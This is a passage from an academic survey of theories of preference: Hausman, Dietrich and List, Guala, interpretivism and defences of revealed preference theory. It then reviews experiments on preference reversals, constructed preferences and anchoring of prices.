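Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, restates his view that a preference is a subjective, total, comparative evaluation. An *evaluation* is a ranking that influences choices. A preference is *comparative*, whereas a person can want one thing without ranking it against anything else. It is *subjective* because it ranks options as the agent understands them, and *total* because whatever influences her choices, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, does so by influencing this ranking.

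Hausman's use of "preference" to mean a total ranking departs from everyday speech. Jill might say that she would prefer to go to the beach but has promised to visit her uncle, as if the promise were separate from her preference. In Hausman's terms, the beach comes first only in a partial ranking, based on her own enjoyment. Once she has taken the promise into account, she prefers the visit. Economists need a total ranking because they use preferences to predict what people will do. If a promise could change Jill's choice without changing her ranking, economists could not predict her choice from her ranking and beliefs alone.

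A total ranking that held in every situation would be extremely detailed. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much dinner he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the ice cream might drip on his suit. An ordering that took all this into account would have to compare complete states of the world that differ only in the number of scoops. Hausman does not think anyone has such an ordering. He treats it as an idealisation that works tolerably well in some cases, such as choosing a car from a short list.

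In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) objects that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. He also reads Hausman as committing economists to a theory of how people form preferences, in which they weigh every consideration against every other. Hausman replies that a ranking can be total, as opposed to partial, without being careful. Jill's total ranking may rest partly on a whim and may collapse as soon as she thinks about it.

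This reply is a large concession, because it allows preferences to be temporary. If Ana ranks soup above salad only because of a card on the counter, she still has a total evaluation for as long as the effect lasts, and it causes her to order the soup. Hausman's arguments therefore support treating preferences as decision inputs, but they give no reason to think that Ana had such an input before she reached the canteen or will have it tomorrow. He himself remarks that theories of preference construction destabilise the standard theory of choice.

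### Electrons and preference orderings

Hausman argues mainly from what economists need preferences for. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) make a more general argument from the way scientists treat things they can't observe. They define *mentalism* as the view that preferences and beliefs in economic theories correspond to real mental states, and *behaviourism* as the view that these preferences and beliefs only redescribe behaviour.

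Dietrich and List begin by separating the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists can see only the traces of electrons, such as trails of droplets in a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. In the same way, an economist could insist on testing theories only against choices and still hold that the theories are about what goes on in people's minds. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer are mistaken to infer a restriction on the subject matter from a restriction on the evidence.

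Their positive argument has three premises. First, our best theories of economic decisions all include something that plays the role of a preference or a belief, such as an ordering or a utility function. Second, researchers in any normal science provisionally accept that the things their best theories require are real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Third, economics is a normal science. It follows that economists should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

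Dietrich and List hold that a mental state is, at least in part, a state that plays a certain role for an agent. Preferences motivate actions, while beliefs represent the world. This is their answer to a sceptic who might grant that an ordering corresponds to something real but deny that this thing is mental. If something in Ana motivates her choice of lunch in the way a preference would, that is good evidence that it is a preference.

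The argument depends mostly on the premise about normal science, and the comparison with electrons may make preferences look better supported than they are. A utility function can fit the average purchases of Becker's random buyers perfectly, although no buyer has anything that corresponds to it. So a successful theory may contain an ordering that isn't in anybody's head. Physicists have better evidence for electrons, because very different experiments give the same value for the electron's charge. Preference orderings would have similar support if they passed the test of procedure invariance. Whether they pass is an empirical question, and failure would be the kind of independent reason for doubt that the argument allows for.

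Dietrich and List concede that when an agent's choices fit exactly one ordering and raise no further puzzles, the dispute is mostly metaphysical. It starts to matter when several explanations fit the same choices. Their example is another of Sen's polite guests, who takes the medium-sized apple when there are three, but the small one when the large one is gone. She may have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings, she may follow a rule against taking the biggest, or she may want the other guests to approve of her. These explanations lead us to expect different answers if we ask her why, and perhaps different behaviour when she eats alone. A behaviourist has to treat them as equivalent until a new choice distinguishes them, whereas a mentalist thinks one of them may already be correct.

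Economists can treat preferences as mental states without studying the brain. Dietrich and List accept that everything about a person's mind depends on physical facts, but they deny that the best explanation of her behaviour must therefore be physical. When a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we could in principle trace the signals from its nose through its neurons to its muscles, but it is much easier to suppose that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the owner then puts food in the living room, where the cat can smell it, we only have to change the belief to predict where the cat will go. A neural explanation would need an unmanageable number of changes. Dietrich and List therefore think that Gul and Pesendorfer have, at most, made a case for *brainless* economics and presented it as a case for mindless economics. Brain data can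 still help to decide between rival explanations.

### Dispositions with many causes

Guala agrees with Hausman that preferences aren't behaviour, but he doesn't think they have to be mental either. He takes them to be *dispositions*. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and we can know and use this fact without knowing any chemistry. Tony's preference for Pizza Vesuvio is likewise a disposition to go there, given certain beliefs and circumstances. If we know he has this disposition, we can predict that he would go elsewhere if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza, without knowing what in him produces this behaviour.

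The same disposition can have different causes, even within one person. Suppose pepperoni pizza once made Tony ill. The next time somebody offers it, he refuses because his stomach turns. The time after that, he feels fine but remembers the illness and decides against it. Later he refuses out of habit. Guala thinks Tony has the same preference on all three occasions.

Different agents can also have the same pattern of preferences for different reasons. A buyer comparing three cars, for example, might rank them X, Y, Z on comfort; Z, X, Y on speed; and Y, Z, X on price. To save effort, he compares two cars at a time and picks the one that wins on more counts, so he prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Similarly, the three members of a university hiring committee might rank the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. If they vote on two candidates at a time,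 Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form the same kind of cycle as the buyer's, but the voting rule produces the committee's cycle, and no member has cyclic preferences. Advice on how to think about cars might therefore remove the buyer's cycle, but the university would have to change its rules to remove the committee's.

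Biologists apply the theory of choice even more widely. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". He compares "preference" to "force" in physics because both are abstract terms whose content differs from case to case.

Dietrich and List could reply that they also define mental states by their role, whatever fills that role. Guala answers that this kind of mentalism makes it hard to see why economists fought over it. In his view they were arguing about whether economics should use the findings of human psychology, and a broad definition of "mental" doesn't settle that. To this extent the disagreement is about words. Hausman accepts Guala's point about committees and crabs and now limits his own account to human preferences.

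The dispositional view at least distinguishes Ana's habit of taking the leftmost dish from a taste for curry. If she only has the habit, she has no disposition to take curry wherever it stands. This is true even if the cook never rearranges the counter, just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet.

### Preferences as real patterns

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett offered another position, often called *interpretivism*, between mentalism and behaviourism. On this view, a person has a preference if the best interpretation of her behaviour as a whole ascribes it to her. No separate item in her head needs to correspond to it.

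Davidson was concerned with the circle that Hausman's argument relies on. An interpreter who knows neither what Romeo believes nor what he wants can explain in many ways why he drank the poison. Perhaps Romeo knew that Juliet was alive and wanted to be rid of her. Davidson's solution was to work out beliefs and desires together, favouring interpretations on which people are mostly reasonable and mostly right about the world. This is the *principle of charity*. A man who wanted to be rid of Juliet would have had no reason to marry her in secret or to hurry back from exile at the news of her death. Dietrich and List use the same principle when they refuse to call the polite guest irrational.

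According to Dennett's paper *Real Patterns* (1991), such an interpretation is more than a useful fiction if it captures a real pattern, which is one that lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them one by one. With five dishes there are 26 menus with a real choice, and recording what Ana picks from each takes about 38 binary digits, since there are roughly 2³⁸ possibilities. If her picks fit a strict ordering, 7 digits are enough, because there are only 120 such orderings. If she departs from the ordering on one menu, recording which menu it was and what she took instead needs 6 more digits. The total of 13 is still well below 38, so the ordering captures a real pattern. An interpretivist can therefore still attribute the ordering to Ana, even though a single exception can violate the axioms of revealed preference.

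An interpretation must also predict what Ana would do, and it can draw on everything she says as well as what she orders. Dennett could therefore distinguish her habit of going left from a taste for curry. He disagrees with mentalists about cases where several interpretations remain equally good after all of this is considered. He held that there may then be no deeper fact about which one is correct. For Dietrich and List, there could be such a fact even if nobody ever found the evidence to settle it.

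### New defences of revealed preference

Two philosophers have recently argued that Hausman and others were too quick to dismiss revealed preference theory. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that examples of false belief force a concession, but she thinks it is a small one, which she calls "a limited mentalism". On her proposal, economists can take account of what people believe when describing their options and still treat preferences as behaviour. Romeo's options are then the ones he believed he had, death or life without Juliet, and his choice correctly reveals that he preferred death.

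This answers the false-belief examples. Tony chose from a menu that didn't include Vesuvio, so he reveals nothing false about his taste in pizza. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, though an observer would see both walk into the same restaurant. To find out what each man chose, the observer must find out what he believed, which requires assumptions about what he wanted. Thoma could reply that economists don't need a theory of how to discover beliefs. That seems reasonable for groceries, since shoppers mostly know what is on the shelves, but less so for insurance or elections, where people often disagree about what they are choosing.

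Under limited mentalism, Romeo's choice in the tomb doesn't establish that he prefers living with Juliet to dying, because he never thought he had that choice. Thoma needs to appeal to what he *would* have chosen, which her definition allows. A definition that used only actual choices would fail anyway. Hausman, for example, has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he doesn't prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he prefers toast to bran flakes and also bran flakes to toast.

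Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. To predict that Romeo would choose life if he believed Juliet was alive, we must ascribe to him a present disposition that depends on his beliefs, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference. This last step is probably the weakest in his reply. He has accepted that committees can have belief-dependent dispositions without having human psychology, so depending on belief doesn't obviously make a disposition mental. Thoma may therefore be able to keep her view, but only in a version that is hard to distinguish from Guala's. That version would not restore Samuelson's hope of dropping everything except observed choice.

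In another argument, Thoma imagines drinking coffee one morning because she likes the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. An ordering that covers both mornings has to rank options like "tea before an important meeting". People have desires about coffee and about staying calm, but they don't seem to have attitudes to every drink in every circumstance. Thoma concludes that the preferences in decision theory can't be the desires of everyday psychology. Hausman replies that her choices are no more finely divided than her desires. She drank coffee one day and tea the next, and someone who had recorded her drinks for months would still be surprised when she took tea for a sore throat. He seems right that the problem arises for choices as well as desires. Neither Thoma's mind nor her record of choices contains the full ordering, so either the theorist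 has to fill it in or Thoma has to form parts of it as new situations come up.

In *A Unificationist Defence of Revealed Preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) responds to two objections to the view that preferences are patterns of choice. The first is that such preferences seem unable to explain choices, because nothing explains itself. The second is that they seem unable to provide causal explanations, which science should provide where it can. Vredenburgh answers that both objections rest on a view of explanation that a revealed preference theorist should reject. She recommends a *unificationist* view, on which scientists explain things by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. On this view, we would explain why Ana ordered soup on Tuesday by showing that the order belongs to the same pattern as all her other lunches.

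This gives economists a respectable sense in which a summary can explain, and it fits Dennett's idea that a good pattern is a short description. But it doesn't by itself explain Romeo's suicide, which fits into a pattern with his other actions only if we mention what he believed. A pattern in Ana's past lunches also can't show whether she would eat more salad if the cook moved it, since that depends on what causes her choices.

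### Preferences that no decision could express

All of these views start from choices, but people also have preferences that none of their choices could express. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) mention a preference for one season over another, and preferences about what one would do as emperor of Rome.

Suppose Ana holds lottery ticket 417 and would much rather it won than 418. Her choices between tickets don't show this preference, since she would have been equally happy to buy 418. A defender of revealed preference could ask which ticket she would pick if she could choose the winner. But Ana might refuse to pick because she is too honest to fix a lottery. She hopes that 417 wins by luck, and nobody can choose that, because a ticket chosen to win doesn't win by luck. Thoma could fairly answer that economists have no use for this preference.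 Hausman's account easily accommodates it, since he lets people rank outcomes they can't control, and the preference helps explain why Ana keeps the ticket somewhere safe.

Preferences about the past are harder to explain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour of it later today. He would much prefer to learn that he had the ten hours yesterday, but nothing he does can make either true. If a preference is a disposition to choose, no circumstance could trigger this one, unless the disposition also includes feeling relief when the nurse tells him that the surgery is over. An interpretivist can take into account both his relief and everything he says. Hausman defines an evaluation as a ranking that influences choices, which this comparison will never do. Hausman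 could reply that the comparison belongs to a larger ranking of states of the world, and that other parts of that ranking do guide Parfit's actions.

That reply isn't available for the Weather Watchers, whom Galen Strawson describes in *Mental Reality* (1994). They are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the weather. They have thoughts, feelings and desires, and may strongly hope for sunshine, but they can't act and have no disposition to. If such creatures are possible, a creature can prefer sun to rain even though none of its preferences has ever influenced a choice or ever could.

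Revealed preference theory implies that Weather Watchers have no preferences, and so does Guala's account, at least if its dispositions must be dispositions to behave. Interpretivists would have no behaviour to interpret. Hausman would have to say that Weather Watchers have evaluations of some other kind, which economists can ignore. Dietrich and List could allow that Weather Watchers have preferences, because they treat motivating action as a sign of a preference and leave open whether it is essential. But their argument for believing in preferences starts from theories that explain behaviour, so it could not give us a reason to believe that Weather Watchers have any.

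One might doubt that the case makes sense, because if a state never leads to action, it is unclear what makes it a preference for sun rather than a dread of it. The natural answer is that the creature is glad when the clouds part and disappointed when they close. Anyone who accepts this answer no longer defines preference by its connection with choice, and must instead explain how feelings add up to a ranking, since being glad of both sunshine and snow doesn't by itself put one above the other.

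Unlike Weather Watchers, people can tell us what they prefer. Parfit's patient, for example, can tell the nurse which operation he hopes he has had. But he will never have to choose between the operations, so no choice he makes could show that his answer was wrong.

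## Preference reversals: two ways of asking, two orderings

Unlike Parfit's patient, someone offered simple gambles can both name a price for each and choose between them, so we can compare the two answers. Procedure invariance requires the prices and the choices to give the same ordering. By the late 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people's prices for gambles depended mostly on the amounts of money, while their choices depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing. It should then be possible to design two gambles so that people would choose one but put a higher price on the other.

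### One pair of bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

A bet's expected value is its average payoff per play over many plays. For the safe bet this is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95, and for the long shot it is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94. Since the two are almost equal, a sensible person could prefer either, but she should put the higher price on the one she prefers.

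A student in one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments faced nearly the same pair, with points instead of dollars. The safe bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and the long shot an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. According to the interview transcript, he chose the safe bet all three times they asked. He also named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet three times, giving 400 points for the safe bet every time, and 500, 650 and finally 550 for the long shot.

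These answers could make him vulnerable to a money pump. An experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then buys the safe bet from him for 400. The experimenter owns both bets again, and the student has lost 150 points. This sequence assumes that he would pay as much for the long shot as he would demand for it. People often ask more when selling than they would pay when buying, so he might refuse the first trade.

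### From the laboratory to the casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. The table gives the share of choices that conflicted with the prices the same person named.

| Participants | Payoffs | Price they named | Chose safe bet, but put higher price on long shot | Chose long shot, but put higher price on safe bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 83% of safe-bet choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
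| 66 students | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Real | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness alone should cause reversals in both directions, but in each experiment the predicted kind was much more common than the opposite kind. The difference was smallest when students gave buying prices. Students selling a long shot asked, on average, $3.56 more than its expected value, while students buying one offered close to that value.

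The students in the first experiment also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they were consistent. So the reversals don't seem to come from pairs that the students found hard to tell apart.

In the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried hard to get considered answers. Each man made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. To discourage haggling, the researchers used a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. After the seller names his price, a roulette wheel determines a counteroffer. If the counteroffer is at least as high as his price, he sells the bet for that amount. Otherwise he plays the bet. His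 best policy is to name what the bet is worth to him. If it is worth 400 points to him and he asks for 550, he misses a counteroffer of 500 and keeps a bet worth only 400. Even so, six of the 14 men reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so sometimes.

The experimenter then explained the inconsistency to eleven of the men and pressed them to remove it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing the money pump demonstrated, and two refused. One man said he had used "two different models" for choosing and pricing and wouldn't change them.

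Lichtenstein and Slovic later ran the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In one pair, the safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Slovic reports that the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but put a higher price on the long shot about 88 per cent of the time. The rate was 87 per cent among those who had chosen the safe bet, so it must have been about 89 per cent among those who had chosen the long shot. A gambler's choice therefore barely predicted which bet he would price higher. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals for bets with negative expected values too.

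The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen reasons why reversals might not matter to economic theory. For example, students might not think carefully about imaginary money, might ask for high prices out of a habit of bargaining, might have to pick a bet when they were indifferent, or might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid their participants, let them say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and for changes in wealth, and ran the sessions themselves.

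The reversals persisted, and Grether and Plott reported that real incentives made them stronger. Robert Reilly later put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still a substantial number.

### Intransitive preferences or wrong prices

Grether and Plott thought their results suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lay behind even the simplest human choices. But a reversal can come about in two ways. Someone's choices might be cyclic and so fit no ordering, or her choices might fit one ordering while her prices fit another.

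Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these apart in 1990. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The experimenters look for cases where an amount of cash they fixed beforehand, say $4, lies between her two prices. They also ask her to choose between that cash and each bet. If her prices matched her choices, she would take the long shot over $4 and $4 over the safe bet. Her two answers identify what went wrong:

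| $4 or the long shot? | $4 or the safe bet? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $4 | Her choices form a cycle |
| $4 | $4 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $4 | Safe bet | She did both |

In the first row, her prices agree with her choices, but she chooses the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet. In the second row, she chooses $4 over a bet after saying she wouldn't sell it for less than $5.

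Participants reversed at the usual rate of 40 to 50 per cent. Of these reversals, 10 per cent involved a cycle and 90 per cent violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" here means only that a participant's price was too high to match her choices. The experiment can't show that her choices, rather than her prices, express her true preference.

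Cycles are a small part of the effect, which counts against theories that explain reversals by giving up transitivity, such as those of Loomes and Sugden (1983) and Fishburn (1985). Other economists kept transitivity and gave up a different axiom of expected utility theory. Without that axiom, the roulette-wheel procedure no longer guarantees that people state their true prices. Their account may be right, but it can't explain why reversals were most common in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, which used no wheel and paid nobody for their answers.

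The result also suggests that choosing and pricing may each look orderly on its own. Pricing always does, because numbers can't form a cycle. Anyone who names a price for every bet produces a complete and transitive ranking, whether or not she had one before.

### Why the answers differ

In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price an attractive bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for everything else. Someone who starts from $4 for the safe bet hardly needs to adjust, but if she starts from $16 for the long shot, she has to come down by about three quarters to reach its expected value, and people tend to stop too soon. One student, pricing a long shot that offered a 7 in 36 chance of winning 900 points, defended his price by saying it was less than half of what he could win. When the experimenter pointed out the odds, he said he had thought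 about them when choosing but not when pricing.

The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students put a higher price on the long shot (a correlation of 0.55), but this had no effect on which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses affected their choices but had no such effect on their prices. When the long shot had the larger possible loss, students chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the safe bet had the larger loss. If both kinds of answer came from one ordering, anything that moved a bet up or down in that ordering should have affected both.

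Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky later hypothesized more generally that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their answer, which is called *scale compatibility*. A price is in dollars, so the dollar amounts would count for more, while a probability has to be converted. If this is right, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money. With prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, the rate fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

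Compatibility should also produce reversals where there is no risk. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74 per cent took the earlier payment. But when asked for the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

David Schkade and Eric Johnson tested the idea by tracking how long people looked at each piece of information on a computer screen. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Those who didn't reverse showed little difference. These looking times are evidence of how people reached their answers, which can't be learned from prices and choices alone.

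Compatibility doesn't explain why so many reversals remained when the prizes were dinners and cinema passes. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed a second cause, the *prominence effect*. People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In their best-known problem, one road-safety programme would save more lives than another, but at a higher cost per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of people took the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally good. Suppose the missing number was the cost of the programme that saved more lives, originally $55 million, and someone wrote $40 million. She must think the programme too expensive at $55 million, so we can infer that she favours the other one. By this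 reasoning, only 4 per cent of this group favoured the programme that saved more lives.

This probably happens because people need a reason for a choice, and "it saves more lives" is a good one. To fill in the missing number, they have to decide how much money a life is worth, and that reason doesn't settle the amount. Julie Irwin and colleagues found the same pattern when, in 41 per cent of cases, people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Pricing a bet is also a kind of matching, so the chance of winning may be the prominent attribute that leads people to choose the safe bet.

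Preferences can reverse even when both questions ask for the same type of answer. In the 1990s Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one of which had far more entries but a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Among people who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more. Everyone named a price, so scale compatibility can't explain the difference. Hsee argued that few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number means little to them until they can compare it with another, while a torn cover is plainly a defect on its own. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students gave a similar account of his prices, saying that his view of the long shot changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

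Hsee's reversals, though, are weaker evidence against a standing preference than the reversals with bets. A buyer who sees the second dictionary learns something about how many entries dictionaries have, so one who has always wanted as many entries as possible could behave exactly as Hsee's participants did. This explanation fits the bets less well, because each bet's description gives all its chances and payoffs.

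### Slovic's question

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of reading them off a "master list". In his account, they may set a price by adjusting a starting figure, choose by the most prominent attribute, or ignore small differences and think up new considerations until one option seems to win on every count. He limited the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that Ana constructs her liking for curry every day.

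Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if two procedures give different orderings. For the pairs of bets, it seems defensible to say that the students had partial preferences before anyone questioned them, though perhaps not an ordering. They surely preferred more money to less, which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's analysis takes for granted, and a better chance of winning to a worse one. These preferences are partial because each compares bets in only one respect. Ranking a safe bet against a long shot also depends on a rate of exchange between money and chances, and the students seem to have had no settled rate.

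This matters to economists, who have long used surveys to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air or for protecting wetlands. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that the designers of such surveys should act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". They recommended taking people through the relevant considerations one at a time. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who describes the treatments and then asks the patient to decide may be helping to form the preference she means to respect.

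### One ordering plus error

Economists who doubt that people construct preferences have two main replies. One is that each person has a single ordering but makes mistakes when reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a simple version in 1971. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability that he gets his preference wrong when choosing, and s the probability that he gets it wrong when pricing. He will choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in two cases: if he prefers the safe bet and errs only in pricing, or if he prefers the long shot and errs only in choosing. The probability of this is

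p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The probability of the opposite reversal is

pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

If p is one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, however large the errors. But in the first experiment, 42.5 per cent of all responses were reversals of the predicted kind and 3.1 per cent were of the opposite kind. Other values of p allow a difference, but they don't fit the rest of the data. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved the equations for all four combinations of choice and price, and found that p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.32 in the three experiments, which is impossible because it can't exceed 0.25 for any probability p.

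Models do better when they are flexible enough to let errors be larger in pricing than in choosing, or larger for some bets than for others. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by both randomness in choice and the type of answer people have to give. Errors plausibly differ between the bets, because hardly anyone will ask much more than $4 for a bet that can't pay more than $4, but a price for the long shot can be too high by $10.

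But errors of that sort don't cancel out. If the selling prices in the first experiment were right on average, the average student valued the long shots about $3.60 more than the safe bets. That makes it hard to explain why students chose the safe bet half the time and said they felt strongly about it. A model can avoid this problem by assuming that prices for long shots are too high on average, but it then implies that pricing and choosing give systematically different orderings. It can keep a single true ordering only by treating one procedure as faulty, and the data don't show which one is.

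Random error better explains the reversals that remain after practice. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, these reversals were about equally common in both directions, as we would expect from people who have one ordering and sometimes make mistakes.

### Discovering a preference

Plott offered a different defence in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, describe his *discovered preference hypothesis* as the claim that people have coherent underlying preferences, but that experiments may not reveal them unless participants have enough opportunity and incentive to discover which actions best satisfy those preferences. On this view, the students had an ordering all along, and their first prices were wrong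 only because they had never priced a gamble before.

The best evidence for this comes from markets. At first, reversals persisted both when Knez and Smith let participants trade the bets with each other and when Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran inconsistent participants through an actual money pump. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though Collins and James say only that Cox and Grether reduced them. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Cox and Grether compared market and non-market versions of the same tasks to find out why behaviour differed between them.

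These results limit what we can conclude from Lichtenstein and Slovic's students. A professional who trades similar gambles all day probably has a consistent ordering of them. But most people choose a career or a surgical treatment only a few times, and nobody uses a money pump to train them out of inconsistent choices. The discovered preference hypothesis may be true of these decisions too, but the market experiments aren't evidence that it is.

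The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any reversal on too little practice unless they say in advance how much is enough. Cubitt and colleagues note that the hypothesis appears to protect expected utility theory from contrary evidence, and they work out which distortions it predicts so that experimenters can control for them. Plott had earlier accepted, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but he wrote that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That reason supports using a preference ordering only as a summary of behaviour.

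Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis, although he had once held a similar view. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky's most famous paper called departures from expected utility theory "normatively unacceptable" and argued that people would normally correct them if they could. The 1971 interviews partly support this argument, since nine of the eleven men changed an answer.

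But people can become consistent without discovering a preference. The student who asked 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet can escape the money pump either by cutting his price for the long shot to below 400 or by choosing the long shot from now on. If he already had an underlying preference, only one of these corrections is right, and practice should lead him to it wherever he starts. If he is still constructing his preference, he may settle on whichever correction his training encourages. Reversals would become rarer in both cases, so to tell them apart, experimenters would have to start people off differently, for instance by suggesting different prices, and see whether experience brings them to the same ordering.

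## Which preferences are stable over time, and why

Calling Ana's preference for soup over salad stable can mean that she had it before anyone asked, or that she will still have it next month. Either can be true without the other. She may have formed the preference in the queue because a colleague asked, and kept it ever since, or she may have walked in with a craving for soup that was gone by evening. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), part of a debate among marketing researchers, makes the general point that stable preferences are compatible with theories of preference construction.

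So asking Ana again next month can't show that her preference existed before the first question. Experimenters can learn more by interfering with her first answer and seeing whether her later answers match it.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), did this with 55 business students. They showed the students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer counted, and each student could really end up buying one product. The digits have nothing to do with the products, but they had a large effect on the average prices, in dollars:

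| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | 8.64 | 16.09 | 8.64 | 11.73 | 12.82 | 9.55 |
| Middle fifth | 13.45 | 29.27 | 12.55 | 18.09 | 15.82 | 12.45 |
| Highest fifth | 26.18 | 55.64 | 27.91 | 37.55 | 30.00 | 20.64 |

Students with the highest numbers typically offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet about 95 per cent of students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. They seem to have known which wine was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

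The ordering across different kinds of product looks less stable. On average, students with the lowest numbers priced the chocolates above the trackball and the average wine, while those with the highest numbers priced them below everything else. Each group had only eleven students, so this difference may be due to chance.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average wine and $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, the price is within her range, so almost anything may affect her answer. But once she has said yes, the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her. In this process, which they call *imprinting*, the first answer is partly arbitrary, and later answers of a similar kind are consistent with it.

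To rule out the possibility that the students just didn't know how much they would enjoy the products, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant high-pitched tone for 30 seconds before pricing it. They asked some people whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. People who had started with 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, compared with 60 cents for those who had started with 50. Both groups asked for more when the tone was longer, and the gap between them did not shrink over the nine trials.

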